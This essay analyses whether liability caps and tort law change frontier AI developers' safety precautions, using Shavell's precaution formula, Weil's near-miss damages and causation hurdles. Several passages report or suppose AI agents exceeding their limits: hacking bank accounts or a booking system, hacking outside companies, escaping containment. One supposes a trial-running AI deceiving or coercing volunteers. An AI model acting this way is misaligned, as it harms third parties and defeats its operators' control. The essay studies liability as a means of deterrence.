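# Do Frontier AI Developers' Safety Decisions Respond to Liability?

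## What the dispute over AI liability caps is about

In the United States, people harmed by an AI system can sue the company that built it for damages. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most at stake. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer's liability exposure combines the damages it could owe and the chance that it will owe them. Some proposals would limit this exposure by capping damages or having the government cover the largest losses. Opponents assume that developers take less care when they stand to pay less. Others reply that competition, leaders' convictions, reputation and ample investor money determine how AI companies behave, so a cap would change little.

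### Tort law in brief

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which an injured person, the plaintiff, can claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. American judges built most of it case by case, but each state has its own version, and legislatures can amend it. Its most general rule is that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or damaging their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, not only to its customers. For example, if a criminal uses a chatbot to write a computer worm that disables a hospital's machines, the hospital may have a claim against the chatbot's developer. A customer may be in a weaker position than a stranger. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability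 Work? (Part II)* that software companies disclaim all liability in the terms of service that users have to accept.

Most claims of this kind rest on negligence, which means the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence of negligence, and so is ignoring practices that the rest of the industry follows. Obeying the regulations helps a defendant but does not normally rule out liability. A developer that spends money on precaution (anything costly that lowers the chance or size of harm) therefore reduces both the chance of an accident and the chance of losing in court if one happens.

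Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, gives the example of a tiger, whose owner is liable in many places for anyone it hurts. American courts apply the rule to a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They rarely add to the list, and they usually don't hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object it has sold.

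Product liability is a separate body of rules for manufacturers. It is only partly strict, though lawyers often call it that. Ball notes that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to a negligence test. The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts had mostly decided it does not, except when the software is inside a physical object. That may be changing for AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case against the chatbot company Character.AI in which the court let a product liability claim go forward.

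A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss. Under long-standing doctrine, a court can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

### Caps, shields and backstops

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a company must pay. A liability shield removes liability altogether if the company meets stated conditions. A government backstop is a promise to use public funds to pay losses above a set amount. Victims are compensated for losses above the limit under a backstop but not under a cap. This difference matters much less to the developer's own calculation, because both arrangements limit what the developer pays.

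Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and that the developer would certainly have to pay for it. Its expected liability, the probability of paying multiplied by the amount, is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million and halves the risk is worth buying, because it saves the company $50 million. If liability is capped at $1 billion, the same safeguard saves only $5 million, and a company that looks only at damages will skip it. A backstop that starts at $1 billion gives the same result, because the developer pays the same amount. Under a shield, the developer has a strong reason to buy the safeguard if the shield's conditions include it, and no reason otherwise.

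American law already limits liability in some industries. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear power companies can owe for an accident, requires them to carry insurance up to the cap, and leaves the public to bear most of any loss above it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Ball lists further waivers for Covid vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers, and suggests that AI developers might accept a regulator in exchange for a safe harbor or firm limits on liability. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed a conditional shield for frontier developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution even about conditional shields, because a company that has met the conditions gains little by doing more, and because AI safety practice is too new to lock in.

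A cap or backstop with a high threshold affects only lawsuits over very large harms. A cap set above everything a developer could pay would not reduce its incentive to prevent those harms, because it couldn't pay a larger judgment anyway. The practical dispute is therefore about losses that exceed the cap but that the company could still cover.

### Which safety decisions could change

"Taking care" covers several different decisions inside an AI company, and damages may affect some of them but not others. The company decides what safeguards to put in the product, such as filters that stop it from helping with a cyberattack, and how much testing to do before release, including evaluations for dangerous capabilities. It also decides how to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and how to keep the model itself inside its test environment. It can hold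 back a finished model until it knows more, slow the training of the next one, or decide not to build a certain kind of model at all.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three hypothetical cases at the easy end of this range, and find it plausible that existing law would hold the developer liable in all of them. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages machines around the world. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it or adding reasonable safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. In each case, the plaintiff can name something the company should have done, such as better containment, more testing or a safeguard. A duty to test more would indirectly require some delay, because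 testing takes time.

The pace of training is harder for liability to influence. A plaintiff has to connect a particular failing with a particular injury, and much of the harm that haste might cause would come through other companies' actions. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) gives the example of Meta publishing a model openly, which helps Chinese laboratories catch up and leads OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts someone. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for that injury. Negligence suits are similarly unlikely to affect the choice to build a model at all, though strict liability could, since even a careful developer would have to pay for harm. Liability may also fail to prevent theft by a foreign state's hackers, because a developer may be unable to keep them out however much it would owe.

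If a lawsuit leads a company to add a warning for distressed users, that is an effect of liability, but it is weak evidence that damages could lead the company to slow a training run.

### The positions

Weil wants liability at the center of AI governance. The argument begins with a negative externality, in which developers gain from training and releasing powerful models while other people bear much of the risk. The textbook remedy is to make the developer bear the cost. A tax does this well for carbon emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide has a roughly known effect. Weil argues that nobody can put a price on an AI laboratory's risky decision in advance, but courts can often trace the harm afterwards. Regulators also know less than the companies, and they are better at enforcing established practices than at getting anyone to invent new ones. A company that expects to pay for whatever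 harm it causes has a reason to look for new ways to prevent it.

Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable, require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and allow punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Weil firmly rejects the nuclear model, arguing that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers or their insurers should carry the risk of the worst outcomes. Weil concedes that liability alone fails if catastrophe comes without smaller accidents first, and that it does not fully deal with a race between companies or countries.

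Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a supporting role, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, that the largest harms would exceed what any company could pay, and that cases can take years or decades, with most settling before a judge makes new law. They add that if companies judge their own risks, the ones most eager to release will be those that most underestimate the danger, and that damages awards would not fix this. Still, they see tort law as a stopgap while regulation is missing and a useful addition once it exists, partly because many courts in many states are harder to lobby than one agency. They disagree with Weil less than the two papers' titles suggest, since both think that damages can change what developers do.

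Ball is more doubtful, holding that liability does little to make companies guard against catastrophe because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of mind. Ball also fears that tort suits could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Both claims can be true, because ordinary lawsuits come often enough for a finance department to budget for them, while a catastrophe has no track record and no agreed probability. A high cap would remove little deterrence if Ball is right about managers, but if Weil is right it would remove the deterrence that society needs most. Ball mentions empirical evidence for the claim about managers but doesn't set it out in the essay, so the claim is still a hypothesis to test.

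Sceptics have reasons beyond managers' psychology to doubt that liability changes developers' decisions. A developer that fears losing its lead may release a model early whatever its lawyers advise. Leaders who believe they are building the most important technology in history may not change course over a damages award. Customers and staff can leave long before a court rules, and a company that can raise billions from investors may treat a judgment as one more expense. Kahn relays an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately rehearsed how to handle the political and public backlash after a major AI incident. This is consistent with executives fearing that backlash more than lawsuits, but an unsourced report about crisis planning can't show what they would do if damages were higher.

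Reputation and a sincere commitment to safety would keep developers' precaution high even under a liability cap, while competition and readily available funding would keep it low even without one. Someone who holds either view can conclude that the cap hardly matters, but the first view is a reason not to worry and the second is a reason to regulate.

### Where US law stands in late 2026

Congress has not settled when an AI developer must pay for harm, so plaintiffs rely mainly on state law. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked the company to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University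 of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what counts as reasonable practice. Calo nonetheless expects negligence law to push companies toward more testing, as it has in computer security. In Europe, a product liability directive covers commercial AI software from December 2026.

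Developers' liability for misuse is especially uncertain. A developer generally isn't liable for someone else's crime if it could not have foreseen it, but judges have room to decide what was foreseeable. State courts have split over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings, and van der Merwe and colleagues think they could split over AI in the same way.

Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* announced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for such harm. After developers disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal penalties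 for hacking. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the civil claims he described would cover only the worse failures. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues at a hearing on September 30 stressed competition with China instead, and that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the proposal as a bill by October 1 (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act, which Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes as making it easier for third parties to sue developers.

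A second set of negotiations concerned a "duty of care", a tort law term that here meant something closer to regulation. Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring the most advanced developers to design against catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that developers had taken reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The plan would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). Tort law is state law, so a broadly worded ban on enforcement could also block lawsuits over those harms, while a narrow one would still allow them. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the session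 after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Democrats won that election and will take control of Congress in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan bills to clarify when AI companies are liable, and that Trahan intends to pursue one. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. For now, a developer deciding how much to spend on precaution has to guess how courts in fifty states will rule.

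## How liability is meant to set the level of precaution

Economists treat the threat of damages as a price on risk. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes should keep spending on precautions as long as each extra dollar cuts its expected damages by more than a dollar. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed much of this theory. People who argue that liability caps make AI more dangerous are applying it.

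### The precaution formula

Let x stand for what a company spends on precaution in a year, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and L for the loss if the accident happens. The chance falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines the best level of precaution as the one that minimizes the combined cost of safety and accidents:

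x + p(x) · L

The sum of precaution spending and expected loss is lowest where the last dollar of precaution reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −p′(x) · L = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of harm changes as spending rises. Some risk usually remains at that level of spending.

The company makes the same calculation with the damages it expects to pay, which may be smaller than L. Victims may be unable to prove which system hurt them, so the company has only some chance, q, of having to pay. It can't pay more than its assets, A, and a court can't order it to pay more than a cap, C. The company therefore minimizes

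x + p(x) · q · min(L, A, C)

where "min" means the smallest of the three amounts. It stops spending when −p′(x) · q · min(L, A, C) = 1. If the company is certain to pay, and its assets and the cap are both at least as large as the loss, it chooses the best level of precaution without a regulator having to work out what that is. Otherwise it stops too soon. Suppose that each additional $100 million halves the remaining risk. A company that expects to pay a tenth as much will then accept ten times as much risk, or spend nothing if the risk starts out lower than that.

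A company that can't pay the full damages it would owe is judgment-proof, and damages beyond its assets don't affect its choices. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In Shavell's model of strict liability, people with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth. A liability cap has a similar effect on a rich company. Under a $10 billion cap, a company with $150 billion has roughly the same incentive to take care as one with $10 billion.

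Voluntary insurance doesn't solve the problem, because seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that the person with $30,000 would never have paid. A government can make insurance compulsory, which restores the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't observe them, compulsory cover may weaken precautions. Shavell imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at stake, it might cut inspections and staff training that don't affect its premium. A government could instead admit only companies with enough assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this can keep out some companies that ought to take part.

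### What a cap changes

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a developer's models carry a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that costs $500 billion, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution prevents $2.5 billion of expected loss a year, so society should want it if it costs less than that. Suppose also that two precautions would each have this effect if adopted alone, one costing $1 billion a year and the other $200 million.

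| The developer's situation | Average payment if the disaster happens | Yearly value of the precaution to the developer | Buys it for $1 billion? | Buys it for $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to pay in full | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Certain to pay, but has only $150 billion | $150 billion | $0.75 billion | No | Yes |
| Has $150 billion and a 30 percent chance of having to pay | $45 billion | $0.225 billion | No | Yes |
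| The same, with a $10 billion cap | $3 billion | $0.015 billion | No | No |

The cap removes the developer's reason to buy the cheaper precaution. It does not affect the expensive one, which the developer's limited assets had already ruled out. More generally, this cap changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $15 million and $225 million. The developer buys anything cheaper with or without the cap. It passes up anything that costs more than $225 million even without a cap, although precautions costing up to $2.5 billion would be good value for society.

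In this example, a cap matters only if it is below $150 billion, the most the developer could pay. Even a fairly high cap can change the developer's decision if the precaution is only just worth buying. At a 30 percent chance of paying, a cap of $130 billion lowers the precaution's value to the developer to $195 million, which is less than its $200 million cost, so the developer no longer buys it.

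A cap also does more damage when the developer had a stronger incentive before it. If the developer had been able to pay in full and certain to do so, the same $10 billion cap would have cut the value of the precaution from $2.5 billion to $50 million, and the developer would have bought neither version. Someone who thinks courts will rarely hold AI companies responsible should therefore expect less harm from a cap than someone who thinks they usually will.

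This result is weaker when accidents vary in size, as real ones do. Shavell shows that a cap on damages reduces care by cutting off the largest possible payments, but a company under a $10 billion cap still has to plan for the full cost of a $2 billion accident. If the same safeguard prevents both small and large accidents, preventing the small ones may be enough to justify it. The cap most weakens the incentive to take precautions that help only against catastrophes.

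### Negligence can do better than strict liability, up to a point

The table describes strict liability. A company has more to gain from precaution under negligence, because it pays nothing if it takes reasonable care. For example, under strict liability, the $1 billion precaution saves only $0.75 billion for the developer that has $150 billion and is certain to face a successful claim if it is careless. Under negligence, if courts treat that precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it removes the whole expected payment of $1.5 billion (1 percent of $150 billion), so the developer buys it.

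Shavell (1986) proved more generally that, under negligence, a company takes the best level of care even when its assets are somewhat smaller than the harm it could do, but not when they are much smaller. The advantage of negligence disappears in the same way when courts are unreliable or the law caps damages. If the developer has a 30 percent chance of paying, its expected damages from carelessness are $0.45 billion, less than the cost of the $1 billion precaution. Adding the $10 billion cap reduces them to $30 million, so the developer skips even the $200 million precaution.

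The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts handle causation. Half of the disasters in the example would happen even with the precaution. If a court could identify those and excuse the developer for them, a careless developer would be liable only for the other half, and negligence would give no more incentive to take the precaution than strict liability. Shavell assumes that courts often lack the information to do this.

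In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan uses this reasoning to defend a negligence standard for AI. His example is a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with one release and $5 trillion with the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might protect it from liability. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can therefore tell its leaders that following or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruin.

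In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer with $5 billion faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of harm. It can spend $10 million to cut the risk to 1 percent, $50 million to cut it to 0.5 percent, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1 percent. Society would want the $200 million program. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the $10 million one, for a total expected cost of $60 million. Under negligence, if courts require the $50 million program, the developer will pay for it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If courts require the $200 million program, a developer that cares only about money will still spend $10 million and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programs, but the arithmetic supports this only for the $50 million one.

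MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care costs money or takes only effort. Victims can't collect money already spent on care, so a company near bankruptcy is partly spending money it would have lost anyway. This effect matters little for a developer that spends $1 billion out of $150 billion to guard against a 1 percent risk.

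### Care and activity

A company chooses both how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell showed that negligence can get the level of care right and still allow too much activity. A careful driver who takes a long detour for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court will ask whether the trip was worth it. For AI developers, activity includes how many models they train and whether they release a particular one.

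In the example, a developer that buys the $1 billion precaution still imposes $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, so the full cost to society is $3.5 billion. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it will go ahead with any model that brings in more than $1 billion. Strict liability would make it count the full cost, but only if it could pay for the harm. Under strict liability, a developer with $150 billion would still go ahead with a model that brings in $2 billion, and would skip the precaution.

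In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask only whether a developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court took a similar view of medicines in 2014, holding that a drugmaker breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found that AI developers had in each case defended themselves by saying they had taken reasonable precautions, never by claiming that nobody could have predicted or prevented their model's dangerous behavior.

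Ramakrishnan is probably right that a developer could be found negligent for releasing a model so dangerous that no release was defensible. That finding is much less likely when a model's risks only slightly outweigh its benefits, because a jury would have to make a close judgment about the value of the whole technology. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer. But a developer that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities would pay for the attacks it enabled without being paid by everyone who used it to defend a network, so Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would suppress useful releases. Weil replies that governments can subsidize the wider benefits directly and shouldn't let developers pass risks on to others as a hidden subsidy.

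### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Neither rule can make a developer pay for a loss far beyond its assets, and an extreme catastrophe might leave no working court to sue in. Economists' remedy for defendants who often escape payment is to raise the damages when they lose. If a company pays in only 30 percent of cases, Shavell's rule multiplies the damages by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. This works for losses the company can afford but adds nothing when the original judgment would already bankrupt it.

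Under Weil's proposal, courts would award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, in lawsuits over near misses. For example, an AI system running a clinical trial might struggle to find volunteers and secretly deceive or coerce people into taking part. The drug then injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Each of the 100 victims would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

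Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N · (CP / CT) · (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the harm and the injuries were all of the same kind, so each receives a hundredth of $2 billion.

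Readers of Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* objected that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. The EP term answers this objection. Weil accepts the danger and would reserve large awards for accidents whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This answer is sound in principle, but it depends on the value of EP, which nobody has measured.

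A more serious problem is that the method weakens as near misses become rarer, well before catastrophe comes with no warning. A $2 billion award makes the developer's expected payment equal to the risk only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion. If it was one in a hundred, it would have to be $200 billion, which is more than the developer in the table could pay. A $10 billion cap that included punitive damages would block both of the larger awards, even though the accident itself did only $10 million of harm.

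Existing law is another obstacle. Few plaintiffs harmed by AI could prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, and the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how far such damages can exceed the harm. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the harm. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024) calls this use of punitive damages unprecedented and warns that it would require a change across all of tort law. Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages deter too little, but admits that courts couldn't easily make an exception for AI alone and thinks legislation is the more likely route.

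Trout also expects juries to improvise their estimates of catastrophic risk and to reach widely varying figures, so companies may find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, Weil answers that juries only need to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. Weil also argues that any other policy needs an estimate of the same risk, and that a regulator has to make it earlier and with less evidence. But experts disagree so widely about catastrophic risk that nobody can tell whether juries would be right on average. Developers with different views of the risk would also expect very different awards.

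Trout's alternative is for the government to insure developers against these disasters and charge a fee for each large training run. A regular survey of experts, including the developers, would set the fee, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Developers would pay the fee even if no near miss ever occurred, and they would know in advance which risks to reduce to lower it. The plan therefore does not rely on rare warnings, but the fee would still depend on a contested estimate of catastrophic risk.

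### What the formula assumes about developers

If the formula describes AI companies well, their precaution should rise when they expect to pay more and fall when a cap reduces what they could owe. This prediction depends on several assumptions.

In the formula, the company knows how likely an accident is and how much each precaution would help. For catastrophes, AI developers can only rely on their leaders' estimates of the risk. Leaders who think the risk is near zero will expect almost no liability, whether or not it is capped, so they will see little to gain from reducing it.

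The formula also treats the company as one person spending its own money. In practice, executives make the decisions and shareholders bear the losses, up to the amount they invested. Some leaders may also care more about safety, or about being first, than about profit.

The formula counts only damages as the cost of an accident and only spending as the cost of precaution. It leaves out reputation, although Shavell shows that customers who can judge a product's risk will pay less for a dangerous one, which can make a company careful even without liability. Bystanders have no such influence. The formula also leaves out the competitive effect of delay. A developer that delays six months for testing might lose its lead over competitors, which could be worth far more than the testing budget.

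Finally, the formula treats q, the chance of having to pay, as something the company can't change. A real company can lower it by hiring better lawyers or by keeping fewer records of what it knew. If that is cheaper than making its models safer, higher damages could increase concealment without increasing precaution.

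## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A person harmed by an AI system must complete about seven steps to receive any money, and if any step fails, the developer pays nothing. Together, these steps determine q, the probability in the precaution formula that the developer has to pay.

### From harm to payment

Someone must first notice the harm, which is certain for a death but not for a quiet theft of data. The victim must then discover that an AI system was involved and work out which company built it. Attribution means proving that a particular company's system caused a particular harm, so the victim must also show cause in fact, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

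Courts also require proximate cause, which is missing when the defendant's link to the harm is too remote or unforeseeable. This requirement matters most when a criminal misuses a model, because a court may hold the criminal alone responsible. Finally, the victim has to sue before the legal deadline and then win or settle.

The chance of payment is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before it:

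q = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇

If victims succeed 90 percent of the time at each step, the developer pays in 48 percent of cases. If they succeed 70 percent of the time at each step, it pays in 8 percent of cases, and if they succeed 50 percent of the time, it pays in fewer than 1 percent. For the developer with $150 billion to have a 30 percent chance of paying, victims would have to succeed about 84 percent of the time at each step.

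Negligence makes causation harder to prove because, as Ramakrishnan explains, the plaintiff has to connect the injury to the developer's carelessness, not just to the model. Suppose a developer skipped some safety tests and its model then gave someone dangerous advice. The plaintiff has to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the problem or hold the model back. Weil thinks the opacity of AI models makes this so difficult that developers should be strictly liable instead.

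### Four cases

The table applies the steps to four cases. We assume that in each, the developer's carelessness led to the harm, so a court with perfect information would make the developer pay. The percentages are invented. Each is the victim's chance of completing a step after completing those above it.

| Step | Chatbot and a suicide | Agent breaks into a computer system | Weapons help that a search engine might also give | Modified open-weight model used for hacking |
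|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | 100% | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Finding that an AI system played a part | 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Identifying the developer | 100% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Showing that the harm would not have happened anyway | 40% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Overcoming the argument that someone else is to blame | 90% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Suing in time | 50% | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Winning or settling | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
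| **Chance that the developer pays** | **5.4%** | **9.8%** | **1.8%** | **0.4%** |
| Expected payment per $100 million of harm | $5.4 million | $9.8 million | $1.8 million | $0.4 million |

Shavell's remedy, dividing damages by the chance of having to pay them, would multiply damages by about 10 for the break-in and by more than 250 for the open-weight model. No American court is likely to award multiples that large.

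When a chatbot user dies by suicide, the user's account normally holds the conversations, and the developer's servers may hold them too. A family that finds them knows which company to sue, as in the case behind CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* and the three suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026. It is harder to show that the person would have lived without the chatbot, especially if they were already ill. Even proving this, which lawyers call cause in fact, isn't always enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who tells a chatbot that they are researching AI liability, learns the heights of nearby bridges from it and uses the information to die. The lawyer might have lived without the chatbot's answer, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the developer pay on that ground alone. The case would be much stronger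 if the chatbot had urged the user to die.

An agent that runs on the developer's servers can leave records there, if the developer keeps them, and the computer it attacks may keep its own. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, who might easily have assumed the booking was lost by mistake. If the user never asked for a hack, the developer has no human criminal to blame, but it can still blame the user or the company that customized the agent.

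If an attacker gets help with a weapon from a hosted model, there may again be logs, though the attacker can use a false name or spread questions across several services. Cause in fact is harder to prove. If a search engine would have given the attacker the same instructions, the attack would probably have happened anyway. Letting the developer off would then weaken deterrence little, because refusing to answer probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Deterrence suffers more when the model did make the difference, perhaps by correcting the attacker's mistakes, but nobody can prove it. With several comparable models on the market, each developer can also argue that a competitor's model would have helped just as much.

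The attacker's own decision to kill gives the developer another defense. In a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Some people in the industry think the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, but leaves open how far liability should extend.

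Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so the developer has no log of what they do with it. Investigators may have to find the attacker's machine before they can tell which model the attacker used. The attacker may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new data, and the original developer will then blame the harm on that change. Ramakrishnan describes a case with no attacker, in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. This argument against liability is weaker when a developer releases a dangerous model publicly, since it can expect somebody to remove the safeguards.

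A developer that gives away its model's weights can still be held liable. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the assumption of immunity to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. In practice, the missing evidence protects the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can make causation harder to prove by choosing the riskier way to release its model. Under negligence, Ramakrishnan argues, the developer must weigh this advantage against a greater chance that a court will find the release careless. But that risk matters only if a lawsuit gets far enough for a court to rule on carelessness. In the table, even if the plaintiff were certain to win at the final step, the chance of payment for the open-weight model would rise from 0.4 percent to only 1 percent.

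### How courts can help plaintiffs who lack proof

When a machine does something plainly wrong, a court can infer that somebody was careless without learning exactly what went wrong inside it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to apply the same reasoning to AI models under negligence law. It would cover models whose behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, and those that clearly fall short of the safety people can legitimately expect. A chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusions is one example. Either the developer missed a serious risk it should have found, or it found the risk and released the model anyway. In the milder version of the rule, the jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction but doesn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer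 loses unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

Such a rule would help in the first two cases, where the plaintiff can point to something the model did wrong. It would help less in the other two, because a model that gives a criminal an accurate answer has done what the user asked. The plaintiff would have to argue that the malfunction was the model's failure to refuse. The rule would also prove only carelessness, so the plaintiff would still have to show which model was involved and that it caused the injury.

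Courts have other ways to relax the requirement to prove causation, and Ramakrishnan relies on them to answer Weil. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, many judges let the jury presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), writing that if conduct was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. In an older shipping case, a captain did not go back to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but an appeals court ordered full damages.

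Judges tend to accept weaker proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks Weil exaggerates the obstacle, and speculates that judges might dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation under strict liability. The precedents show that a claim can succeed despite uncertainty. They help much less when the developer is unidentified, because a plaintiff has to know which company to sue before showing how careless it was.

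American courts have made one well-known exception. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters, and decades later the daughters often couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them collect damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

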